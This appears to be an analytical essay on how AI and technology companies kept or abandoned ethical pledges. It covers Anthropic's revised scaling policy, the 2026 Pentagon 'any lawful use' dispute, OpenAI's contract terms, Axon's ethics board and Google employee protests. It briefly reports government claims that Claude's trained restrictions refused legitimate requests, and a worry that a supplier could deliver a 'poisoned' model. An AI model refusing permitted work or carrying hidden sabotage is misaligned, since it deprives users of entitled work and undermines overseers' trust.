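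Anthropic revised its safety policy in stages to take account of competitors. A footnote in the October 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic made much larger changes in February 2026, when it separated the measures it would take on its own from those it thought the whole industry should take, and dropped its promise to stop alone whenever its safeguards fell short. It said it would delay development if it both led its competitors and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a published plan for improving safety.

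Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may end up less safe, because the least careful developers then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the change understandable but worrying. The old policy had thresholds that could halt development at a definite moment. He feared that without them, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

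Competition from rivals is a stronger argument here than it was for Google. A pause is meant to reduce a danger to everyone, and it may fail if other labs build the same system a few months later. A company can refuse to make weapons because it does not want to take part in killing, and that reason still holds when a competitor accepts the order.

The new condition is still flawed. If every lab promised to slow down only when it was in the lead, all but one would be exempt at any time, and the leader would benefit from believing that its lead was small. Outsiders could not easily correct that belief, because the leading labs do not release their strongest models.

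The table gives the position after each edit. "Reversed" fits the scaling policy because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. The change could also be called "narrowed", because the policy still requires a delay in some circumstances.

| Promise | How the company changed it | What it told the public | What remains | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's exclusions | Deleted the bans and kept a balancing test | Announced new principles but not the deletion | No list of excluded uses | Reversed |
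| OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" | Deleted the words | Described a rewrite for clarity; a reporter found the deletion | A ban on weapons; national security work needs approval | Reversed |
| Meta's ban on military use of Llama | Excused the US and allied governments and their contractors | Announced it | The ban, for everyone else | Narrowed |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Excused selected agencies by contract | Announced the practice, not each contract | Bans on weapons and surveillance, with exceptions | Narrowed |
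| Anthropic's promise to pause | Made it depend on rivals | Announced it, with reasons | A delay if Anthropic leads and the risk is significant | Reversed |

### Stricter terms, but for whom?

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) have the opposite impression of how these documents change. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, they mention in passing that terms "typically become stricter over time". They compared five AI companies' terms as they stood in November 2025, so they did not measure any change. Their concern was that rules written to prevent abuse may also prevent academics from studying it.

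The impression may well be right for those users. OpenAI's national security clause applies to university teams funded by a defence ministry, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct way for such a team to request the approval it needs. The Pentagon, by contrast, obtained its permission by negotiating a contract. Anthropic prohibits systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which creates difficulties for psychologists. Researchers who try to break a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses risk violating the companies' rules against doing so.

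A company can have good commercial reasons to set stricter rules for the public than for governments. A rule against misuse by ordinary customers loses it few sales and helps it deny responsibility when something goes wrong, but a rule that excludes an army may lose it a very large contract. In terms of the survival condition, the rule for ordinary customers lowers the company's legal risk, while the gain from dropping the rule against armies, G, grows as armies buy more AI.

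In health care, a company can market its products aggressively while keeping its terms cautious. OpenAI states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any condition, and Anthropic's terms require human oversight when customers use Claude in health care. Both companies launched health products in January 2026. Davidson and colleagues see a broader shift of responsibility from the companies to their users.

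Their comparison also shows the limits of judging companies by their broken promises. They found a specific ban on developing weapons in only two of the five sets of terms, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and none in those of Google, the Chinese lab DeepSeek or Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI drew criticism for weakening its military ban, yet in late 2025 its published terms still restricted weapons work more explicitly than those of three competitors.

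## Government purchasing pressure and the "any lawful use" dispute of 2026

AI labs can normally choose when to change their usage policies. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, took away that choice in January 2026, when its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all its contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Such a clause lets the department use a product for any purpose the law permits, whatever the supplier's usage policy says.

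A lab can usually refuse one customer an exception and lose only that customer. Refusing is harder when a very large buyer demands the same term from every lab within a few months. The buyer would have to compromise or go without if every lab refused, but a lab that refuses alone loses a lot of business and prevents little, because the buyer gets a comparable model from a rival. Hegseth made use of this when he told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised its concerns.

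### From four contracts to an ultimatum

In July 2025 the department awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025). The Intercept later sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the four labs agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange data with the department.

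The table lists the main events that followed. Most of the dates come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department tells Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions before a wider deployment of Claude |
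| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders the "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the clause |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses in public |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces that he will designate the company a supply-chain risk; OpenAI signs an agreement for classified networks |
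| 2 March | OpenAI announces an amendment on domestic surveillance |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation formal |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the designation |
| April | Google reaches an agreement with the department |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
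| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the department by 2 votes to 1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the use of the supplier's products in government work. Two laws are involved, and Congress wrote the first because it feared attacks on military computer systems through a globalised technology industry.

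### What Anthropic would not sign

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the defence department's work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks out a target, decides to attack it and launches the strike by itself. During the negotiations Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions, but not these two.

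Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two red lines in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made possible things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do.

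If Anthropic one day judged Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons, it could drop its ban on them without contradicting what it told the Pentagon in 2026. Axon also cited reliability in 2019 when it kept face matching off its cameras, and it later announced that the technology had improved. Anthropic's argument about surveillance would apply until legislators updated the law, however good Claude became.

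Anthropic's red lines were also less absolute than they sounded in public. According to Michael, the company's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have offered this as a concession, but it became one of the government's main grievances.

### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the president and the American people would decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Adam Bry of Skydio made much the same argument a few months later when he disowned his company's pledge.

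The government also had a practical worry: a commander who relies on an AI model needs to know before an operation that it will work, and asking the supplier for permission is impractical in combat. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation that the existing contract clearly allowed. The D.C. Circuit found such concerns sufficient in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation then left the department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

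Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed a brief in support of the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a "mission-critical" supplier that takes the business and reserves control over lawful military uses.

The government's evidence was weaker than its argument. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin examined an incident the government's lawyers had cited repeatedly, Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to resolve the problem. Amodei had also told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation in question. Lin also found it undisputed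 that Anthropic cannot alter Claude, shut it down or read the department's prompts once the model is on a military system.

The government changed its account of how Anthropic might interfere with Claude. Michael first declared that Anthropic might well switch Claude off or alter it before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model, and the government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" one. That is possible in principle, since nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. But the department tests each new version before using it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models.

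The accountability argument also doesn't justify everything the government did. It gives the department a good reason to buy from someone else, which nobody disputed. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, and Lin confirmed that the department could choose its own suppliers. But Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sewed army uniforms from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

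The government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In his ultimatum to Anthropic, Hegseth warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

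### Two laws and two courts

The department used two laws against Anthropic, and the company had to challenge each action in a different court. The older law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the risk may come from "any person", which makes the government's task easier because a supplier need not be an adversary to count as a risk. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a decision made under the 2018 law.

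In California, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what the older law allowed. She gave weight to the timing. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the department gave the company a top-secret security clearance and nobody recorded a supply-chain concern. The designation came only after the disagreement became public, and in his memo justifying it, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin decided to set the designation aside and bar the government from enforcing the wider ban.

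The judge's ruling did not restore Anthropic's position in the Pentagon. After she temporarily suspended the measures in March, the department's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Her case did not cover the designation under the 2018 law.

The appeals court upheld that designation on 25 September. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao had signalled doubts about Anthropic's case in May, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two judges rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

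The rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, but they have very different implications for other suppliers. Under Lin's reading, a company that refuses a contract term and publicly explains why should lose only the government's business. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a refusal can contribute to a finding of national security risk, and the department may then also stop its contractors from using the company's product in department work, so a company that keeps a pledge could lose customers who never objected to it.

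Anthropic made a similar point when it asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result. The court does not appear to have answered the request, and the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

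### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Trump and Hegseth moved against Anthropic. It announced three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two match Anthropic's. But according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, Anthropic wanted to ban these uses even where the government considered them legal, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

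Neither company has published its full contract. The table compares what is known from OpenAI's own account and from Lin's ruling.

| Issue | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | The department may do what the usage policy allows | The department may use the system for "all lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | In February, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; since March, no intentional domestic surveillance |
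| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of such weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Safety filters | Anthropic trains limits into the model but cannot change it after delivery | OpenAI runs the filters and can update them |
| Monitoring | Anthropic cannot see how the department uses the model | OpenAI says it can check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines |

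OpenAI's weapons clause is narrower than its red line. The clause rules out using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department writes its own policy, so it could narrow the restriction without asking OpenAI.

OpenAI says this cannot happen, because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today" and would hold the department to them even if they were later relaxed. The published wording only partly supports this. The clause on testing autonomous weapons cites a Pentagon directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which suggests the parties meant that version. The clause on human control has no such date, and the surveillance clause doesn't specify the versions of the laws in force in February 2026. The surveillance clause cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act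 of 1978, for example, but the year is part of that law's usual name and doesn't exclude later amendments. An unpublished clause may settle the matter.

A contractual reference to existing law gives the supplier some protection, even though the department has to obey the law anyway. If the department broke a surveillance law, it would also breach the contract, so OpenAI could terminate. If the contract does freeze the rules, the old standard would still apply after the law changed. Without a freeze, the reference adds no restriction of its own, and the supplier is relying on the same laws that Amodei considered out of date.

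### "Shall not be intentionally used"

OpenAI's original surveillance clause drew immediate criticism, partly because it protected only "private information". According to Axios' *Scoop*, that would have let the department buy Americans' location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went back to Michael to rework the contract. He told employees that OpenAI should not have rushed to announce the deal and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

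Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The words "shall not" create a duty, and a breach would give OpenAI grounds to end the contract. If the contract said only that a model "should not be used for" surveillance, the department could argue that this was advice about proper use rather than a promise.

The word "intentionally" weakens this protection. Suppose an analyst uses the model to search foreign messages, and the model also compiles a file on the Americans who appear in them. The department could say it never intended to watch those people. Amodei had warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI would also have to prove what the department meant to do, which is harder than proving what it did.

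The amendment's second sentence is stronger. It says the department understands the limit to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data it has bought. This is probably the most valuable concession OpenAI won, because it explicitly covers a practice that the February wording appeared to permit. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". But the first sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so government lawyers could argue that it forbids only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI would reply that the amendment would have been unnecessary if it only restated existing law.

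The department also assured OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. This matters because much of their work is secret and falls under separate legal rules, known as Title 50. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the contract does not cover Title 50 work, according to Fortune (2026). But The Intercept pointed out that no outsider could tell whether the assurance about the NSA was binding. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic she had no obligation to share contract language. She also said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

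### Who controls the filters and who can check

OpenAI's best argument concerns enforcement. The company wrote that other labs had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work, and Lin's findings about Anthropic support this. Anthropic's two restrictions were "a purely contractual limit" that it could not enforce by technical means. A safeguard in the military version of Claude recorded risk scores for the department's prompts, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

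OpenAI, by contrast, said that it would provide the model only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and involve security-cleared employees. If this works as described, OpenAI could notice a forbidden use, whereas Anthropic would have had to learn of one from the news. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons need a model that runs on the weapon itself, which its contract doesn't allow. That is persuasive for a drone that may lose its radio link, but less so for a weapon with a dependable connection, such as a gun that guards a base, where only the filters and the contract's other terms could prevent autonomous use.

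In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI and had reason to think badly of the agreement, but outsiders cannot easily prove him wrong, because the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February agreement is fully redacted in the contract papers released to The Intercept. Biddle reports that the same agreement lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including military commands. Engineers there may see misuse that would otherwise stay hidden, but their main job is to help the military use the system, and they may be reluctant to report the people they work with.

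OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a violation. The events of 2026 make that threat less credible. If OpenAI withdrew from classified networks over a disputed use, the department would see it much as it saw Anthropic in February, and the appeals court has since upheld the department's response to Anthropic.

OpenAI's control over its filters also fits poorly with the government's case against Anthropic. The department excluded Anthropic as a risk partly because the company might interfere with Claude, although Anthropic had no access to deployed models. On the same day, the department signed with OpenAI, which says it retains "full discretion" over filters that it can update while the military is using the system. The department may have trusted OpenAI more because OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause. If so, Anthropic's technical power over the model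 mattered much less to the department than its terms did.

### The disputed "minimal refusal" clause

AI models refuse some requests because their makers train them to. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that one contract document called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to that version of the contract.

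OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed" to such language. He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement did not contain it. The Pentagon also said the document was not final.

The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The government's account of the document changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the correct version would follow at some point. A Pentagon spokesperson then said the phrase did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. This is a weaker denial than OpenAI's, because it would be true even if an earlier version, since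 replaced, had contained the phrase.

On either account, the department wanted a model that seldom refused, but only the correct version of the contract can show whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one. The 27 February agreement has the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the text beneath it is redacted. The Intercept disclosed in the article that it has a legal dispute with OpenAI over copyright.

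A model with a low refusal rate may still have limits. The ordinary ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for airstrikes, a sensible restriction for the public that would make it useless to an air force for that task. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". She was also uneasy about private companies deciding which guardrails should constrain a state at war. That concern is close to Hegseth's, but she regards such decisions as a state's obligations, while he wants "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose.

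### Google and the other suppliers

Google's April 2026 agreement caused less confrontation. Google had already deleted the weapons ban from its AI principles in 2025, so it had no comparable red line for the department to challenge. The new agreement's text is not public, but it presumably contains the "any lawful use" clause, since Hegseth's memo required that clause in every AI contract. The Intercept obtained documents from Google's 2025 contract, and these have no oversight section like OpenAI's. However, they do not include the agreement for classified networks, which may have one.

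On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the AI developer Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Some of the other companies may have negotiated limits as good as OpenAI's or better, but neither they nor the department have told the public enough to hold anyone to those limits.

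With eight suppliers under contract, the department could do without Anthropic. OpenAI had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms and to settle its differences with Anthropic. OpenAI also said it had told the government that the designation was wrong. But by signing when it did, OpenAI reduced the pressure on the department to compromise.

### The price of refusing

Anthropic's two red lines count as held, because it refused to drop them and no breach is documented. An undocumented breach is possible for any "held" pledge, but it is harder to rule out here because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. According to Biddle, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That would not breach the ban on autonomous warfare if people decided on each strike, and the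 military says they did, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. When asked, Amodei said he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military technology at the University of Cambridge, is sceptical of the red lines for another reason. She told Biddle that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced them long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military. An autonomous system is not necessarily a weapon, so the contracts do not prove that either company crossed its red lines. But Anthropic's refusal protected two specific limits and did not keep the company out of warfare.

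The refusal put far more money at risk than the original contract was worth. The 2025 contract had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's annual ceiling. Anthropic gave this estimate while asking the court for relief, and Lin's orders prevented much of the damage, but the government's lawyers did not rebut the estimate.

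The survival condition for pledges, in which the cost of abandoning one (R + L + I) must exceed the gain (G), assumes that a company loses nothing by keeping its word except the business it turns down. In 2026 the government added a penalty for keeping it. If P is the expected cost of that penalty, the pledge survives while

R + L + I > G + P

For Anthropic, P was probably much larger than G. A government can also raise P quickly, while G grows only as fast as demand for the product.

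The known losses are smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Several federal agencies cut off access to Claude within days of Trump's order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government's lawyers argued in California that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

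The government's lawyers also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Lin replied that this reflected her March order, which had suspended the measures. In April, the NSA and NASA reportedly began to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Amodei discussed the model with senior White House officials. Anthropic had a product that parts of the government still wanted and enough money to sue in two courts. A smaller supplier with the same red lines might have had neither, and might have accepted the clause before the public heard of any disagreement.

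## Ethics boards and employees as a check on reversal

Anthropic kept its red lines in 2026 because its leaders chose to. When leaders want to drop a promise, employees and advisers may be the only people who hear of the plan in time to object. They can also leave, or threaten to, which raises I, the internal harm from breaking a promise. People at Axon and Google have tried this several times since 2018, with very different results.

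### Axon's board votes on an armed drone

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about Project ION, its plan to make a Taser that police could attach to drones and robots. The board had some reason to expect Axon to listen, because the company had kept face matching off its body cameras on the board's advice and had withdrawn a tool that collected data from social media. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), which nine former board members wrote with staff of the Policing Project, is the fullest account of what followed.

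The board examined only the use it found most persuasive. A handheld Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A flying Taser might let them keep their distance without killing anyone. The board spent about a year designing a trial to test this. The trial would require a supervisor to unlock the weapon before each use, officers to be at the scene, and local legislators to approve the programme. Axon would also need a way to disable the drones of a police force that misused them.

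The board then voted 8 to 4 that Axon should not run even this trial. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot dead more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police would follow them. Police departments already have rules for ordinary Tasers, and some officers break them with little risk of personal consequences. Axon could choose careful departments for a trial, but the country has about 18,000 departments, and an officer fired from one may find work at another. The evidence that Tasers replace guns was also mixed. A study in Chicago found that officers who received Tasers used force 10 per cent more often overall and did not use their guns any less.

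Some members also worried that if Axon sold the first armed police drone, competitors might follow with cheaper ones that lacked the safeguards, and that Axon would then be under pressure to relax its own.

### The announcement and the resignations

In late May 2022, a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Rick Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The drones would sit in school ceilings, and a remote operator would fly them using the schools' cameras. Smith told Reddit users that a drone might carry up to four darts and could ram the attacker if the darts failed, according to Fortune (2022).

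The board had discussed schools only briefly and had never evaluated this use. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, said he "begged Rick not to go public" without the consultation that the board's operating principles required, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Members also thought the idea impractical, because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot open a door.

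Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had known their role was "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that this went too far. Axon paused the project within four days of announcing it. According to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), the company now said that the announcement "was intended to initiate a conversation".

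| Power | What the board had |
|---|---|
| Veto | None |
| Consultation | A promise that Axon would consult it first, with no penalty if Axon didn't |
| Publication | Axon's agreement to a public report on the vote, but also non-disclosure agreements that covered unannounced products |
| Independence | Members with careers elsewhere, on a board that Axon had created and could replace |
| Exit | The freedom to resign together and explain why |

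The vote did not stop Axon, but the resignations did almost at once. By resigning, the members showed the public that the people Axon had chosen to judge its ethics no longer trusted it, when the plan was already attracting criticism. They could speak freely partly because Axon had already announced the drone. Their non-disclosure agreements let them discuss only what the company had made public, so they would have found it much harder to warn anyone about a drone Axon was developing in secret.

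### Axon after the pause

A board can use resignation as a check only once. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. A year later The Markup could find neither public reports from the council nor its operating principles on Axon's website. Axon had promised one or two public reports a year when it founded the old board.

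Meanwhile, Axon was returning to the idea of armed drones. In April 2023 it wrote that "on a longer time horizon" it saw opportunities for robots with less-lethal weapons. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for military and police use. Sky-Hero already sold a device that distracts people with a noise as loud as a semiautomatic rifle. A charitable foundation with Axon shares proposed that the company abandon Taser drones. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of the fatal shootings it had analysed, but it did not share the analysis with The Markup.

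In September 2023 a spokesperson said Axon was still exploring the Taser drone in its research programme and had none for sale. No later statement appears to have changed that position, and no Taser drone seems to have reached the market. The pause counts as lapsed because Axon resumed work on the concept within about a year. Axon has also pledged never to build lethal drones, and that pledge counts as held. The resignations may have delayed the Taser drone by years, but Axon has never promised not to sell one.

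### Project Maven in 2018

Google's employees won a more lasting concession in 2018. Under Project Maven, Google's AI analysed drone footage as part of the Pentagon's process for choosing targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract and published the AI principles that ruled out weapons. Later that year Google also dropped its bid for a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion.

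The employees had several advantages. Maven was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, so Google had little to gain by defying them. Because the contract had an end date, Google could also give them what they wanted by letting it run out, without breaking an agreement with the government. The Pentagon still got its software because Palantir took over the work.

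### The letter of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that they could not otherwise know how the military used their technology. More than 600 people had signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). About a third of the signatories withheld their names for fear of retaliation.

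A day later Google confirmed that it had signed a classified agreement, which reportedly allows any lawful use and gives the company no veto. The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, but Google did not withdraw. It told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that providing access to general models, without building special ones for the Pentagon, was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Google also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

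Some employees then tried to gain formal power. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions as part of a campaign to end American and Israeli military use of Google's AI (AFP, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). Others resigned, including René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, who left in June and said that management had "lost its moral compass". The researcher Andreas Kirsch left DeepMind in October, as did the engineer Sofia Liguori, who had stopped working the day after the April deal by taking sick leave and holiday (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

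*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared reprisals and that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts under its AI principles, offers employees safe ways to raise concerns and has strict rules against retaliation.

### Alex Turner's campaign for one resignation

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had concluded by early 2026 that petitions no longer worked. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) reasons that Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers but not a handful of stars. He thought a large group of senior people would not work either, because Pichai could offer some of them retention bonuses until the group fell apart. Turner therefore focused on one person, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project, who had signed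 the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean and helped persuade him to sign a court brief in support of Anthropic. He also drafted a 25-page framework for government contracts and met Dean for lunch in March. Under the framework, a review body could delay a contract for up to ten days. Pichai could then overrule the body, but his decision would be disclosed to all AI employees in a yearly report. Turner sent the framework to Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. According to Turner, they never gave him an assessment, and Google signed a few weeks later even though senior managers had assured him that it wouldn't.

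Turner believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but probably never made the threat. His evidence is that the agreement contains no binding limits. But the agreement would look the same if Dean had threatened to leave and Pichai had refused, and Turner does not disclose what they said at lunch. Dean left Google in August, but Turner acknowledges that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon, and there were other possible reasons. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a lab with many problems besides military work.

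The campaign may have affected the buyer. Turner quotes a March New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. The employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had reminded them of that decision. A protest can make a company look like an unreliable supplier for years, but this one did not stop the sale.

### Why 600 signatures were not enough

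Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, blames the job market. She told Fortune that layoffs have made technology workers easier to intimidate and that companies hope AI will replace some of them. This may explain why far fewer people signed in 2026 than in 2018, but not why Google ignored senior AI researchers, whom its competitors were eager to hire. Turner, for example, turned down an approach from OpenAI after he left.

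She also said that Google learned from Maven and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). That made organising harder, but Turner could still post in a DeepMind discussion channel. More than 125 colleagues reacted to one of his messages there with a heart, and he used those reactions to find people for his petition.

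Secrecy probably did more damage. In 2018 employees opposed an existing contract that would come up for renewal, while in 2026 they opposed a deal still under negotiation, and their letter reached Pichai about a day before Google confirmed it. Google never announced the agreement internally, according to Turner, who learned of it from a group chat shortly before midnight. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues still didn't know about it days later. But secrecy cannot explain why Google kept the deal after it was in the news.

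OpenAI and xAI had signed similar agreements before Google did, so Google could say it was following the industry. But in 2018 Google gave way to its employees over Maven even though a rival, Palantir, was willing to take over the project.

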